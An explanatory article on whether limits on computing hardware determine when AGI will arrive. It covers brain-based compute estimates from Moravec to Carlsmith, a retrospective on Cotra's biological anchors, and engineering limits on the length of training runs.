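# Hardware as a bottleneck for artificial general intelligence: how limits on computing power affect development timelines

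## What a hardware bottleneck is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly and calls it hypothetical. Building AGI requires both computing hardware and methods for using it, and researchers disagree about which of the two determines when AGI will arrive. Hardware is a bottleneck when its amount or speed limits progress, so that more or better machines would bring AGI sooner.

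*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out an early argument for the importance of hardware. The first premise is that exponential improvement in computers will make processing power beyond that of the human brain cheap within several decades. The second is that people will then probably write software with broadly human abilities within another two decades. The conclusion is that human-level AI will arrive before 2060.

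A newer argument does not rely on a comparison with the brain. Its main premise, which the research organisation Forethought gives in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), is that finding better algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. If that is right, a shortage of hardware slows the discovery of methods as well as their use, and even an unlimited supply of clever researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

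The opposing view is that insight is the bottleneck. The computer scientist McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, held that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers do not yet understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, argued that ideas come slowly because they are rare and build on one another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. Each experiment also takes time, and the next step has to wait for its result.

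That last item is hard to classify as a software limit, because faster hardware would shorten the wait for a result whenever the wait is for a machine. Much of the current dispute is about how often that is the case. The answer matters most for the software intelligence explosion that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software, the improved systems do still better research, and progress accelerates on existing chips.

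### Compute and memory

Writers on AI use "compute" to mean chips, a total number of operations, or a rate of operations. The total is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The rate is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introduction to the subject from a Stanford research programme, compares the total to a distance, because the time a journey takes depends on both the distance and the vehicle. A machine that performs a quadrillion operations per second (one petaFLOP per second) completes 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, one for each second (*AI Sovereignty*, 2026). Manufacturers write the rate as "FLOPS", which looks like the plural of FLOP and can be mistaken for a total.

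NVIDIA reports that its current Rubin graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work) performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, it would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations a day. Ten of these chips would do ten times as much, or finish the same job in a tenth of the time, if the job can be split into parts that run at the same time.

Arithmetic speed is of little use if the chip cannot hold the data or fetch it in time. Memory capacity is how much data a chip can hold in its own memory, which is 288 gigabytes for the Rubin. A model with a trillion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) occupies 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing it takes at least seven Rubins. Memory bandwidth is how fast data moves between a chip's memory and its processing units, and the Rubin's is 19.2 terabytes per second.

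Dividing the Rubin's arithmetic speed by its bandwidth gives about 208 operations per byte. A job that does fewer operations per byte leaves processing units idle. In *What is your GPU*, the chip research centre imec gives a simplified rule that the run time is the time for moving the data or the time for the arithmetic, whichever is longer. *All About Rooflines* works through the extreme case of multiplying two long lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. This takes roughly one operation for every two bytes, so it would use about 0.25% of the Rubin's arithmetic capacity, and doubling the arithmetic speed would not make it finish sooner.

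### Training, experiments and inference

Training adjusts a model's weights until the model performs well, and training compute is the total number of operations used to produce one finished model. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to do a company's own work, and inference compute is the number of operations this takes. A single answer takes far less compute than training did, though a billion answers together may not.

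Experiment compute refers to the operations developers use to find out what to put into the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list what this work involves: trials at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing which ideas work, and training whole models that the company never releases. Some authors call it research compute or R&D compute, but the boundaries differ. Denain and Wu's "R&D compute", for instance, includes the final run.

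In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish one more use of computing power, the inference that AI systems consume when they do research themselves. Such a system needs chips to run on and chips for the experiments it proposes, and these two uses can compete for the same machines.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed for the same result. In *AI software progress*, the research organisation Epoch AI counts better data and training techniques as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability. If training a model of some fixed ability used to take 9 × 10²⁴ operations and now takes 3 × 10²⁴, efficiency has tripled, and the new methods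 have a compute-equivalent gain of three.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency. A company that doubles its chips and triples the efficiency of its methods has six times the effective compute, so it can do what would have taken six times the chips under the old methods. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* converts "physical FLOP" to "effective FLOP" in the same way.

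It is harder to divide the credit for the sixfold gain between the chips and the methods than to calculate the gain. On a logarithmic scale, the chips supply 39 percent of it and the methods 61 percent. But if the company found its better methods by running experiments on the new chips, hardware deserves part of the credit for the 61 percent too. A method may also save much more compute in a large model than in a small one, in which case "three times as efficient" is true only at one size.

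### Four ways hardware could delay AGI

If a finished AGI program were available tomorrow, there might be **too little hardware to run it**. The available machines could be too slow, too small to hold it, or so expensive that only one or two copies could run. The relevant quantities are operations per second, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Brain-based estimates and engineering analysis of chips both bear directly on this possibility. It is also unknown how much the program would gain from extra machines. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) points out that if performance grew faster than hardware, a system that matched a human worker at equal cost would do more than twice the work on twice the hardware.

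Developers will have to create the AGI program themselves, and there may be **too little hardware to train it**. Training requires a total amount of computation, so more time can partly make up for slower hardware. Half the chips can do the same training in twice the time, if the developer can wait that long. Brain-based estimates also apply to training if they cover learning as well as thinking. Measurements of algorithmic progress show how fast the required computation falls, and forecasts under limited compute estimate when the supply will meet that requirement.

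A company might have enough hardware for the final training run but too little to test ideas beforehand. How severe this shortage is depends on how large the tests must be. If small models give reliable answers, a modest stock of chips supports many experiments. If developers can trust only experiments close in size to the largest current training runs, each one uses a large share of the compute budget, and the amount needed grows with every generation. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that, in this second case, compute could remain the main limit on progress even after AI systems take over the intellectual work of research. Economic models try to estimate how much the shortage matters. Discoveries made with little hardware are evidence that it matters less, while company spending on experiments and researchers' opinions provide more direct but messier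 evidence.

The remaining possibility is that **machines are too slow for each test to finish quickly**, however many of them there are. Some calculations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones to finish. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening any one of them takes a technical advance such as faster chips. A larger budget can therefore allow more tests without making each one faster. Engineering analysis can set a lower bound on how long a test takes. Observation inside AI companies and interviews with their staff can show how much of a project is spent waiting.

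### A matter of degree

The more a small increase in an input, such as computing power, would speed up progress, the more severe a bottleneck that input is. This definition is more useful than speaking of a single bottleneck, as people often do, because several inputs can limit progress at once.

A hypothetical research team takes ten days to get from an idea to a result. It spends six of those days waiting for machines and four thinking, writing code and interpreting results. If the machines become twice as fast, the wait falls to three days and the whole cycle to seven, so the team works 1.43 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast machines, the cycle would still take four days, so faster machines alone can make the team at most 2.5 times as fast.

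The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If a step takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* illustrates it with a dish that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 of roasting. Buying pre-cut vegetables reduces the preparation to one minute, but the total time falls by only 23 percent, from 60 minutes to 46.

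Economists measure how severe a bottleneck is with an elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. For the team above, making the machines one percent faster speeds up research by about 0.6 percent, and making the people one percent faster speeds it up by about 0.4 percent. After the machines have doubled in speed, they account for three days in seven and the figures become 0.43 and 0.57, so the people are now the tighter constraint even though their speed hasn't changed.

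Conversely, if AI systems did all of the team's thinking instantly but the machines ran no faster, the cycle would still take six days, a speedup of 1.67 times. This is the simplest form of the argument that compute would limit even fully automated research.

Real teams are more adaptable than the example. When machines are scarce, researchers can think longer and choose their tests more carefully, so each result takes fewer days of waiting. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one sharply limits what more of the other can do. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of thought can largely make up for a lack of machines. Economists estimate the elasticity by fitting production functions, which are formulas that relate inputs to output.

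The example also applies only to faster machines. If the team instead had twice as many machines at the old speed, and its tests could not be split into parallel parts, each cycle would still take ten days, but the team could run two tests per cycle. Whether that would double its progress depends on how much the team would learn from the second test that it did not learn from the first.

### Hardware-limited, software-limited and hardware overhang

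Progress towards AGI is hardware-limited if good enough methods exist, or soon will, but nobody can yet afford the hardware they need. In that case, Sandberg expected the first system to use nearly all the computing power its builders could afford, leaving little for extra copies.

Progress is limited by software if there is enough computing power for AGI but nobody knows what to run on it. More hardware then does little to make AGI arrive sooner, but it affects what happens afterwards, because chips keep improving until someone finds the missing ideas.

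The result can be a hardware overhang, meaning more hardware than a new method needs, which lets the hardware's owners scale the method up at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* concludes that, in that case, many powerful AI systems will probably exist soon after the first one does. Writers use the term in different ways, and *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends defining it each time or avoiding it.

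The discussion under that post also notes that, with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough for human-level AI. For all three terms, then, a claim that the hardware is sufficient means little unless it specifies the methods. Chess is an example. In 1997 it took a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on a personal computer processor from 1994. The 1994 machine was therefore sufficient to run a program of that strength, but the software was missing. Chess programmers may still have needed better hardware to create that software, since they developed and tested Stockfish on far faster computers.

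## Estimates based on the human brain

The oldest argument that hardware determines when AGI will arrive treats the brain as a computer. Its proponents estimate how many operations per second the brain performs, extend the trend in computer prices, and predict the year when a machine that fast becomes affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec was one of the first. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled programming stereoscopic vision in the early 1970s on a mainframe that was much too slow to do it in real time, which implied that matching a whole nervous system was even further off. His adviser, John McCarthy, instead blamed a lack of theory, and joked that the shortfall was "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

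### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. The calculation has three steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images per second, so it makes ten million detections per second.
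2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The third step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume, is the weakest. Moravec put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neuron count would give 10¹² instructions per second, a hundredth of his total. He also assumed very efficient programs. His total works out to 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which he thought was too few to simulate a real neuron but enough to imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

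Moravec reasoned that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person, so the relevant date was when a 100-million-MIPS machine would cost about $1,000. A single AI program had about 500 MIPS to run on in 1998, and reaching 100 million takes 17.6 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubled every 12 months, as it seemed to be doing in the late 1990s, the date would be 2016. It would be 2024 if doubling took 18 months and 2033 if it took two years. Moravec himself predicted the 2020s. Scaling by neurons would move each of these dates 7 to 13 years earlier. A hundredfold error in estimating the brain's computing power therefore shifts the date by only about a decade, as long as the price trend lasts.

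Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary program needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so the machine was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply one thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took their close match as support for the estimate. But that fraction is a guess, and the 3 million MIPS reflect the chess methods of 1997. Stockfish, a more recent program, matches Deep Blue on a 1994 personal computer with only a few tens of MIPS.

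Moravec also argued from history that limited hardware had slowed AI. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers' machines stayed near 1 MIPS because funding had shrunk and more research groups were sharing it. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled yearly, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. Computer chess had access to the largest machines throughout, thanks to sponsors such as IBM, and improved steadily for forty years. This is decent evidence that hardware held the rest of the field back, though chess is a much narrower problem and new methods also arrived in the 1990s. Moravec observed that at around 100 MIPS, programs that learned from examples began to do better than hand-written ones, so faster machines may have helped partly by making learning practical.

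### How wide the range is

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound from the signals between neurons. He assumed that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses (connections) each, and that every synapse carries 100 signals per second of 5 bits each. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹². Extending the trend in supercomputer speed, Bostrom expected machines to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. For the software, his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists might need fifteen years to learn the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to copy them.

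The first date predicted for brain-equivalent hardware was accurate. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, above Moravec's figure for the brain. AGI did not follow, but defenders of the hardware argument can reply that AI researchers did not have Blue Gene/L to experiment on, or that AGI requires more computing power than Moravec's figure. Bostrom also estimated in the postscript that simulating a whole brain at the level of detail of the Blue Brain project, a Swiss effort to model brain tissue cell by cell, would take 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

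The most thorough review is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One adds up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for signalling between neurons and for learning. Another follows Moravec in scaling up from a part of the brain whose function computers can already reproduce. The third uses the brain's energy consumption, and the fourth uses its internal communication. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software.

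The blog post *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) used the middle range of a wider collection of estimates, 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP/s, and priced brain-scale hardware at $1,000 to $1 billion per hour. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and a buyer will pay $500,000 an hour, this hardware was already affordable in 2017. With the pessimistic values, it would become affordable around 2063.

Most of these estimates concern speed. Moravec also estimated memory, at one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 10¹⁴ bytes. Since computers had long offered about one byte of memory for every instruction per second, Bostrom concluded that speed was the critical quantity. AI chips now have much less memory relative to their speed, so by Moravec's figures memory is the scarcer of the two. A single Rubin performs 40 times as many operations per second as his estimate for the brain, but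 it would take about 350 of them to hold 10¹⁴ bytes in their own memory.

### Cotra's biological anchors

A computer fast enough to run a mind may still be far too slow to train one. The 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, by Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra, focuses on training. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive. She instead forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike AGI, transformative AI is defined by its impact.

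Cotra first asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. She based her answers on six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI, in a summary written with her feedback, gives these median values:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that learns from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² |
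| Genome | A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The horizon is the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, the horizon is about one sentence. For running a company, it could be months of experience, so testing each change takes far more computation. The table gives durations in "subjective" time, in which one second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

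The lifetime anchor shows how much the estimates depended on judgement. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform 10²⁴ in that time. Cotra set her median ten thousand times higher because she thought that human designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and that if the low figure were right, AI projects of the time would already have had a good chance of being transformative. Some of the evidence on efficiency came from comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a reader's objection that such comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they provide little information about the algorithms of 2020.

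At the other end of the table, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. A tenfold error in either number would matter little because the anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude.

Cotra gave the three horizon-based anchors 65 percent of the weight, evolution and the genome 10 percent each, and the lifetime anchor 5 percent. She kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that all six were too low. Then she estimated when a developer could afford the training:

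- The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million.
- After a rapid rise up to 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country.
- Better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years or so, up to a total gain of between 100 and 100,000 times, depending on the anchor.

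The result was an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Cotra (2022) later wrote that her median at the time was about 2050, with a 15 percent chance by 2036.

### What the forecast got wrong

By early 2026, 2050 looked late to most people who follow the subject. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander re-examined the inputs, relying on John Crox's comparison, which used Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. The table below compares those measurements with the yearly growth that Cotra's assumptions imply after 2025.

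| Input | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training run | 1.9 times per year | 3.6 times per year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times per year | 3.0 times per year |
| Effective compute | 2.4 times per year | 10.7 times per year |

Alexander gives the expected growth in effective compute as 3.6 times per year, but multiplying Cotra's assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms gives about 2.4 times. At the measured rate, effective compute grows as much in less than four years as she expected it to grow in a decade.

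Alexander mostly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, the input she said she had spent the least time on. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers that found the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading system from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for something nobody has built yet. Later research instead found that methods improved faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones. Her ceilings on total algorithmic progress also look too low. Under the lifetime anchor, she allowed a hundredfold gain over the rest of the century, which growth of three times per year achieves in a little over four years.

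Algorithms account for only about 56 percent of the gap in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest is physical compute, which grew faster than Cotra expected partly because companies ran training for longer, a factor her model left out.

The anchors mattered less than critics had feared. According to Alexander, dropping all of them except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the predicted date, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date matches current opinion but does not confirm the model, since nobody yet knows how much compute it takes to train AGI.

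### Objections from software

Before Cotra's report, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in their 2011 essay *The Singularity Isn't Near* that such forecasts misidentified the bottleneck. They held that AGI software requires a scientific understanding of human cognition, and that this understanding does not grow exponentially. The more researchers learn about the brain, the more special cases and exceptions they have to explain, an effect the essay calls the "complexity brake".

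The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts were their main target, replied that the brain's design cannot be that complicated, because the genome that specifies it is small. He estimated that it holds about 50 million bytes after compression. Moravec had similarly noted that a genome of a few billion bits cannot list the connections of 100 billion neurons, so learning must supply most of the detail. The genome's small size shows that a compact design exists, but a short program can still be very hard to find. Kurzweil also argued that software improves exponentially too, and cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The example supports an early date, but mostly because of better algorithms rather than faster hardware.

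Contrary to what Allen and Greaves expected, developers built today's language models by training large networks on large amounts of data, without first working out how human cognition works. The fifteen years of neuroscience that Bostrom allowed for turned out to be unnecessary for the same reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, made a different objection in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that no biological quantity could be used to predict when AGI would arrive, though he did not think it was far off. Machines would use computation too differently from brains, and new methods would probably overturn the calculation before the forecast date. According to Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky thought Moravec had gone wrong by ignoring training. On this view, the right comparison for training lies somewhere between evolution, which finds what works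 by blind chance, and childhood, in which an efficient learner gets as much as it can from its experience, and better methods make AI training less like evolution and more like childhood.

A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations during childhood, and evolution took about 10⁴¹. Where the computation needed for AGI falls between these figures depends on how good the learning algorithm is, which hardware-based forecasts were meant to avoid having to estimate.

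Alexander's verdict on the dispute is mixed. Progress up to 2026 was smooth and followed compute, as Cotra had assumed, and he saw no change of method as large as the one Yudkowsky expected. The nearest candidate was the shift around 2024 to models that spend more compute on reasoning before they answer. Alexander thought it too small to matter on this scale, though Cotra's model leaves out such a gain because it counts only training compute. Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before 2050 even if existing methods were slow to deliver, because researchers would then look for better ones. His view of the date has so far been closer than Cotra's.

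### If the software comes late

Even if Moravec was roughly right about hardware, the software could take decades longer. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that such a delay would make AGI's arrival more abrupt, because of the hardware overhang. If the program arrives 20 years after a machine able to run one copy became affordable, and hardware prices have halved every 2.5 years, the same money would buy enough hardware to run 256 copies at once. The owners could put all of them to work on AI research, or run fewer at higher speed. None of the copies would need to be taught, since, as Bostrom pointed out, one artificial mind can load what another has learned.

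How abrupt the change would be depends on how much extra hardware improves a system that already works. AI Impacts suggested several places to look for evidence, including existing software and the brains of humans and other animals, but did not investigate any of them. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* reports that, in the best tests that compare species, intelligence rises with the logarithm of brain size. If machines behave the same way, each doubling of hardware adds the same modest amount, and 256 times the hardware gives eight such steps. Even steps like these could matter a great deal. In an example from AI Impacts, each doubling adds twenty IQ points, and the first step above the smartest human might be enough to solve problems that thousands of scientists have failed to solve.

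There may be a surplus even without a late arrival, because training a program takes so much more hardware than running it. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2030 would use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. A cluster that does this in 100 days performs about 5 × 10²¹ operations per second, enough to run five million copies of a program that needs 10¹⁵. But a cluster of Rubins with that speed would have enough memory for only about 4,000 copies if each needed its own 10¹⁴ bytes, as in Moravec's estimate. Many more would fit if the copies did not learn separately, because they could then share one set of weights.

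Shulman and Sandberg's main point holds up well for the number of copies. How fast the copies would improve AI is less certain, because their research may need experiments that use chips that could otherwise run more copies.

### What a brain comparison can establish

The human brain is proof that a physical system with limited resources can think at a human level. If an estimate of its computing power is right and includes everything that matters, that much hardware is enough for some program to do the same, though people may not find that program. Epoch AI estimates that training PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than twice what a brain would perform by age 32 at 10¹⁵ operations per second, yet PaLM was not AGI. Either the estimate for the brain is too low, or the brain's way of learning, including whatever evolution built in beforehand,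 uses computation much more efficiently than PaLM's training did.

The comparison also does not show that AGI needs as much hardware as a brain. Bostrom wrote that AI could not possibly have succeeded in the 1970s because the machines of the time were too weak. That would follow only if no program could do the brain's work with far fewer operations. Evolution was limited to slow cells, and it did not select for brains that minimise arithmetic. In chess, at least, programmers have found a way to reach Deep Blue's level with far less computation.

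Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, made a more modest case for Cotra's method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the anchors useful for setting limits on the date. The evolution anchor gives the outermost limit. Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would exceed all six anchors by 2080, even if algorithms never improved. But the evolution anchor counts only the computation inside animals' nervous systems, and those animals evolved by living and competing in a physical world. A developer who wanted to repeat the search would also have to simulate enough of that world or find a substitute for it.

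## Engineering limits: processing speed, memory and the length of a test

Brain-based estimates concern how much computation AGI needs. The time this computation takes depends on the machine, and engineers can largely calculate it from a chip's specifications.

### The length of a training run

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is about the 16-bit peak speed of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used chip from 2022. In a large run, a realistic utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that goes into useful work, is 40 percent. The cluster then performs 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

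Twice as many chips would halve this time if the work could be divided perfectly. Rubins, which are four times as fast, would cut it to about a week, but only if memory and network connections sped up as much as the arithmetic. Raising utilisation to 60 percent on the same hardware would cut the run to 19 days, and even with perfect utilisation it would still take 12 days.

The same arithmetic applies to experiments. A test that needs one hundredth of the full run's computation takes 29 days on 1,000 chips or seven hours on all 100,000. The company could run a hundred such tests side by side and get every result after 29 days, or run them one after another and get a result every seven hours. The total computation is the same, but running the tests one after another lets each result guide the next test. The number of chips one job can be spread across therefore affects how fast researchers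 learn, as well as how soon a finished model is ready.

Developers can also train a model for longer. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But a run that lasts too long falls behind runs that start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects that if runs stop getting longer, training compute could grow more slowly after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

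### The useful size of a batch

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software calculates how each weight should change to improve the predictions, then updates the weights. The next step starts from the new weights, so the steps must run in order. The easiest way to use more chips is to give each step a larger batch and take fewer steps.

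This stops working well when the batch gets large. A batch is a sample of text used to estimate the best direction in which to change the weights, and once the estimate is precise, more text adds little. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) use a formula from earlier research in which a step with batch size *b* makes 1 / (1 + *B*/*b*) of the progress that an infinitely large batch would make, where *B* is the critical batch size. A batch of that size gets half of the possible progress, and a batch three times as large gets three quarters. Tripling the chips to move from the first batch size to the second therefore makes training only 1.5 times as fast.

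The critical batch size grows with the amount of training data and hardly at all with the size of the model. *Power Lines* (2025) reports that this growth follows a power law. It cites an earlier measurement on a model with 302 million weights, which gave *B* = 22.91 × *D*^0.47, where *B* is the critical batch size and *D* is the number of training tokens. By this formula, ten times the data allows a batch about three times as large, so the number of steps still rises by a factor of 3.4. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the number of steps needed depends much more on the amount of data than on the size of the model.

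Better training procedures can reduce the number of sequential steps. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly and found that it follows a similar trend during training in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They then retrained the smaller model with a batch size that started small and grew as the critical size did. The retrained model did slightly better than the original after 43 percent fewer steps. With enough chips to process the larger batches in parallel, training this way takes much less time.

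### Communication and the minimum time for a step

Chips that share a step also have to exchange data. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. At the end of the step the groups add up their results, which requires each copy to receive about two numbers per weight. If the batch stays the same, communication therefore takes up a larger share of the work in a larger cluster.

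Another arrangement assigns successive layers of the model to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. The later stations sit idle until the first pieces of work arrive. With eight stations and a batch cut into eight pieces, each station is idle 47 percent of the time (7/15). Cutting the batch into 56 pieces reduces this to 11 percent, but the chips then have to read the weights from memory once for each smaller piece. Newer schedules remove nearly all the idle time but need about twice the memory.

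Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a run among chips. In their baseline, the run lasts three months and uses H100s in servers of eight, with slower network links between the servers. They set the threshold at the point where utilisation drops below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain. It lies at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a dense model, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, and at 7 × 10²⁸ for a sparse model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The dense threshold depends heavily on the assumptions:

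| Assumption | Threshold for a dense model (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 baseline | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| All chips linked as fast as those within one server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both of these hardware improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Baseline hardware, but useful batch size grows much faster | 3 × 10³³ |

Runs above the threshold are possible but wasteful. Run size also has an absolute limit that adding chips cannot raise, because each operation takes a minimum time to start and to pass on its result. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this latency at 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 sequential multiplications for one training step, two per block in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and at most 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. With 4 million tokens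 per batch and the common rule of 20 training tokens per weight, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The 29-day run is far from this limit. By the same rule, 10²⁶ operations train a model with about 900 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens, in 4.6 million steps. Each step takes half a second on the cluster. At the 3.6-millisecond minimum, the whole run would take 4.6 hours. Communication between chips would become a problem well before the run got that short, but for a run of this size the number of chips still matters much more than latency.

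Some of the larger brain-based estimates exceed this maximum. Cotra's short-horizon anchor, 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods, would not fit into three months but would fit into a year, because the maximum grows with the square of the time available. It also grows with the square of the batch size, so a tenfold error in batch size changes it a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that the figure is reliable only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

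Since 2024, the largest runs have come closer to the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one fortieth of the baseline threshold. If runs keep growing about fivefold per year, the rate Epoch AI reports for leading language models, they would reach the threshold a little over two years after Grok 4's release in July 2025.

The threshold has probably moved up. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA now connects 72 chips in a rack, compared with eight in a server in the 2024 baseline. The links carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The evidence on batch size also suggests a higher threshold. If developers increase data in proportion to the square root of compute, as the 20-token rule implies, the 0.47 exponent relating batch size to data becomes about 0.24 for compute. That is about midway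 between the one sixth that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used in their baseline and the 0.33 in their optimistic case.

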